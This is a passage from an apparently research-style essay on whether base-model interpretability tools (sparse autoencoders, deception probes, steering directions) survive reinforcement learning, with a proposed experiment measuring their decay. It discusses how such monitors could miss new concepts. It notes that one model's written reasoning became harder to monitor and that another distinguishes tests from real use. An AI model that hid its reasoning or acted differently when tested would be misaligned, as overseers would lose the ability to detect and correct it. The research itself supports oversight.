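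The bias could be large. Suppose a trained model uses 1,000 features, 200 of them new. If researchers can interpret half of the old features and 5% of the new ones, they will identify 400 old features and 10 new ones. New features would then make up about 2% of the features they identified, although the true share is 20%.

This weakens the evidence for reuse but provides no evidence for construction, since researchers would also find few new features if few existed. It also affects some measurements more than others. Researchers can compute reconstruction error, or test whether removing a feature makes the model worse, without understanding what any feature means. These results are therefore more trustworthy than a count of the features researchers could interpret.

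### What retraining can repair

These failures may matter little if researchers can retrain their tools on the new model, which works well for features that have moved. Kissane and colleagues repaired their Mistral SAE by training it on 5 million tokens from the chat model, and it performed about as well as a new SAE trained on 800 million.

Anthropic already fits its interpretability tools to partly post-trained models, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A third-party summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, describes the same practice for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use. So researchers can still get useful information from the internals of recent models, whether or not a base-model dictionary would work on them.

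Retraining makes it harder to say what has changed, though. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts can learn quite different dictionaries, so an unfamiliar entry in a new dictionary doesn't necessarily represent something new in the model. A shared dictionary avoids this problem, but it can introduce the artefacts that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

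Probes have a more basic limit if reinforcement learning produces concepts that people don't have, because a probe needs labelled examples and nobody could label examples of such a concept. Researchers could retrain a deception probe on every checkpoint, and it would still detect what people call deception, even if the behaviour that worried them had come to depend on a different concept.

An SAE needs no labelled data, so it could learn a feature for the unfamiliar concept. Somebody would then have to work out what the feature meant, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the features that increased most on the synthetic tests of misbehaviour is labelled "Word fragments and partial tokens". That may be all it represents, but an automated labeller might give the same description to a feature with an important role that nobody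 had recognised.

Researchers can still study an unnamed feature by ablating it, seeing which behaviours suffer and tracing which other features it affects. People may also be able to learn the concept from examples, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's. These methods take far more work than reading a label and wouldn't be practical for thousands of features.

People can also lose track of a model's reasoning while these tools still work. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. This is evidence about the model's text and doesn't establish that its internal features changed, since a model could write terse or uninformative reasoning while using exactly the features its base model had. A model that writes clear reasoning could also depend on features that no existing dictionary contains.

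### Measuring tool error against training compute

To test whether base-model tools fail as reinforcement learning grows, researchers could fit an SAE, several probes and several steering directions to a base model, then freeze these tools. They would apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model and save a checkpoint each time the compute doubles from 1,000 to 64,000 GPU-hours, then test the tools on all seven checkpoints.

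Parts of this procedure are already in use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, includes activation drift in its list of checks to run on each checkpoint. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains probes at several points in pretraining and tests each one on later checkpoints. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one kind of probe stayed at about 0.75 from step 200,000 to the end, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Probe design evidently affects how long a probe keeps working, so the experiment should include more than one design.

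Researchers could measure each kind of failure separately at each checkpoint. To detect features that have moved, they would subtract the unexplained variance of an SAE refitted to the checkpoint from that of the base SAE, which removes the error caused by difficult text. To detect features that have lost their influence, they would divide the steering effect of each old direction by that of a direction newly found in the checkpoint. A ratio near 1 would mean that the old direction still works.

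Missing entries need a measurement tied to the ability that reinforcement learning improved. Let *A*(*C*) be the model's accuracy after compute *C*, and let $A_{\text{SAE}}(C)$ be its accuracy when the base SAE's reconstructions replace the activations. The share of the gain that the base dictionary can't carry is

$$M(C) = 1-\frac{A_{\text{SAE}}(C)-A_{\text{SAE}}(0)}{A(C)-A(0)}$$

Suppose training raises accuracy from 40% to 70%, but only from 36% to 51% when the activations are reconstructed with the base model's dictionary. The reconstruction preserves 15 of the 30 points gained, so *M*, the share of the gain lost, is 0.5. If *M* stays near zero, the base model's features are enough to support the new ability, although the connections between them could still be new.

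A high *M* would need further checks. If a simple rotation of the activations lowers *M*, the features probably only changed direction. If rotation doesn't lower it but refitting the SAE does, the base dictionary lacked something the trained model uses, and researchers would know where to look for a new mechanism. If even a refitted SAE doesn't lower it, the problem may lie with SAEs in general.

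Researchers should take these measurements both on a fixed set of texts and on answers the checkpoint generates, because a new feature might be active only in the model's solutions. They would also need a control model that continues ordinary pretraining for the same number of updates, because some drift would probably occur under any further training. Only drift beyond the control's should count as an effect of reinforcement learning.

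If *M* rose with compute on the trained tasks but stayed low on others, general drift would not easily explain it. However, *M* is only useful once training has produced a large enough improvement, because an accuracy measured on 1,000 problems has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Researchers can get a usable estimate of *M* when reinforcement learning has added thirty points, but when it has added only three, the estimate is almost entirely noise.
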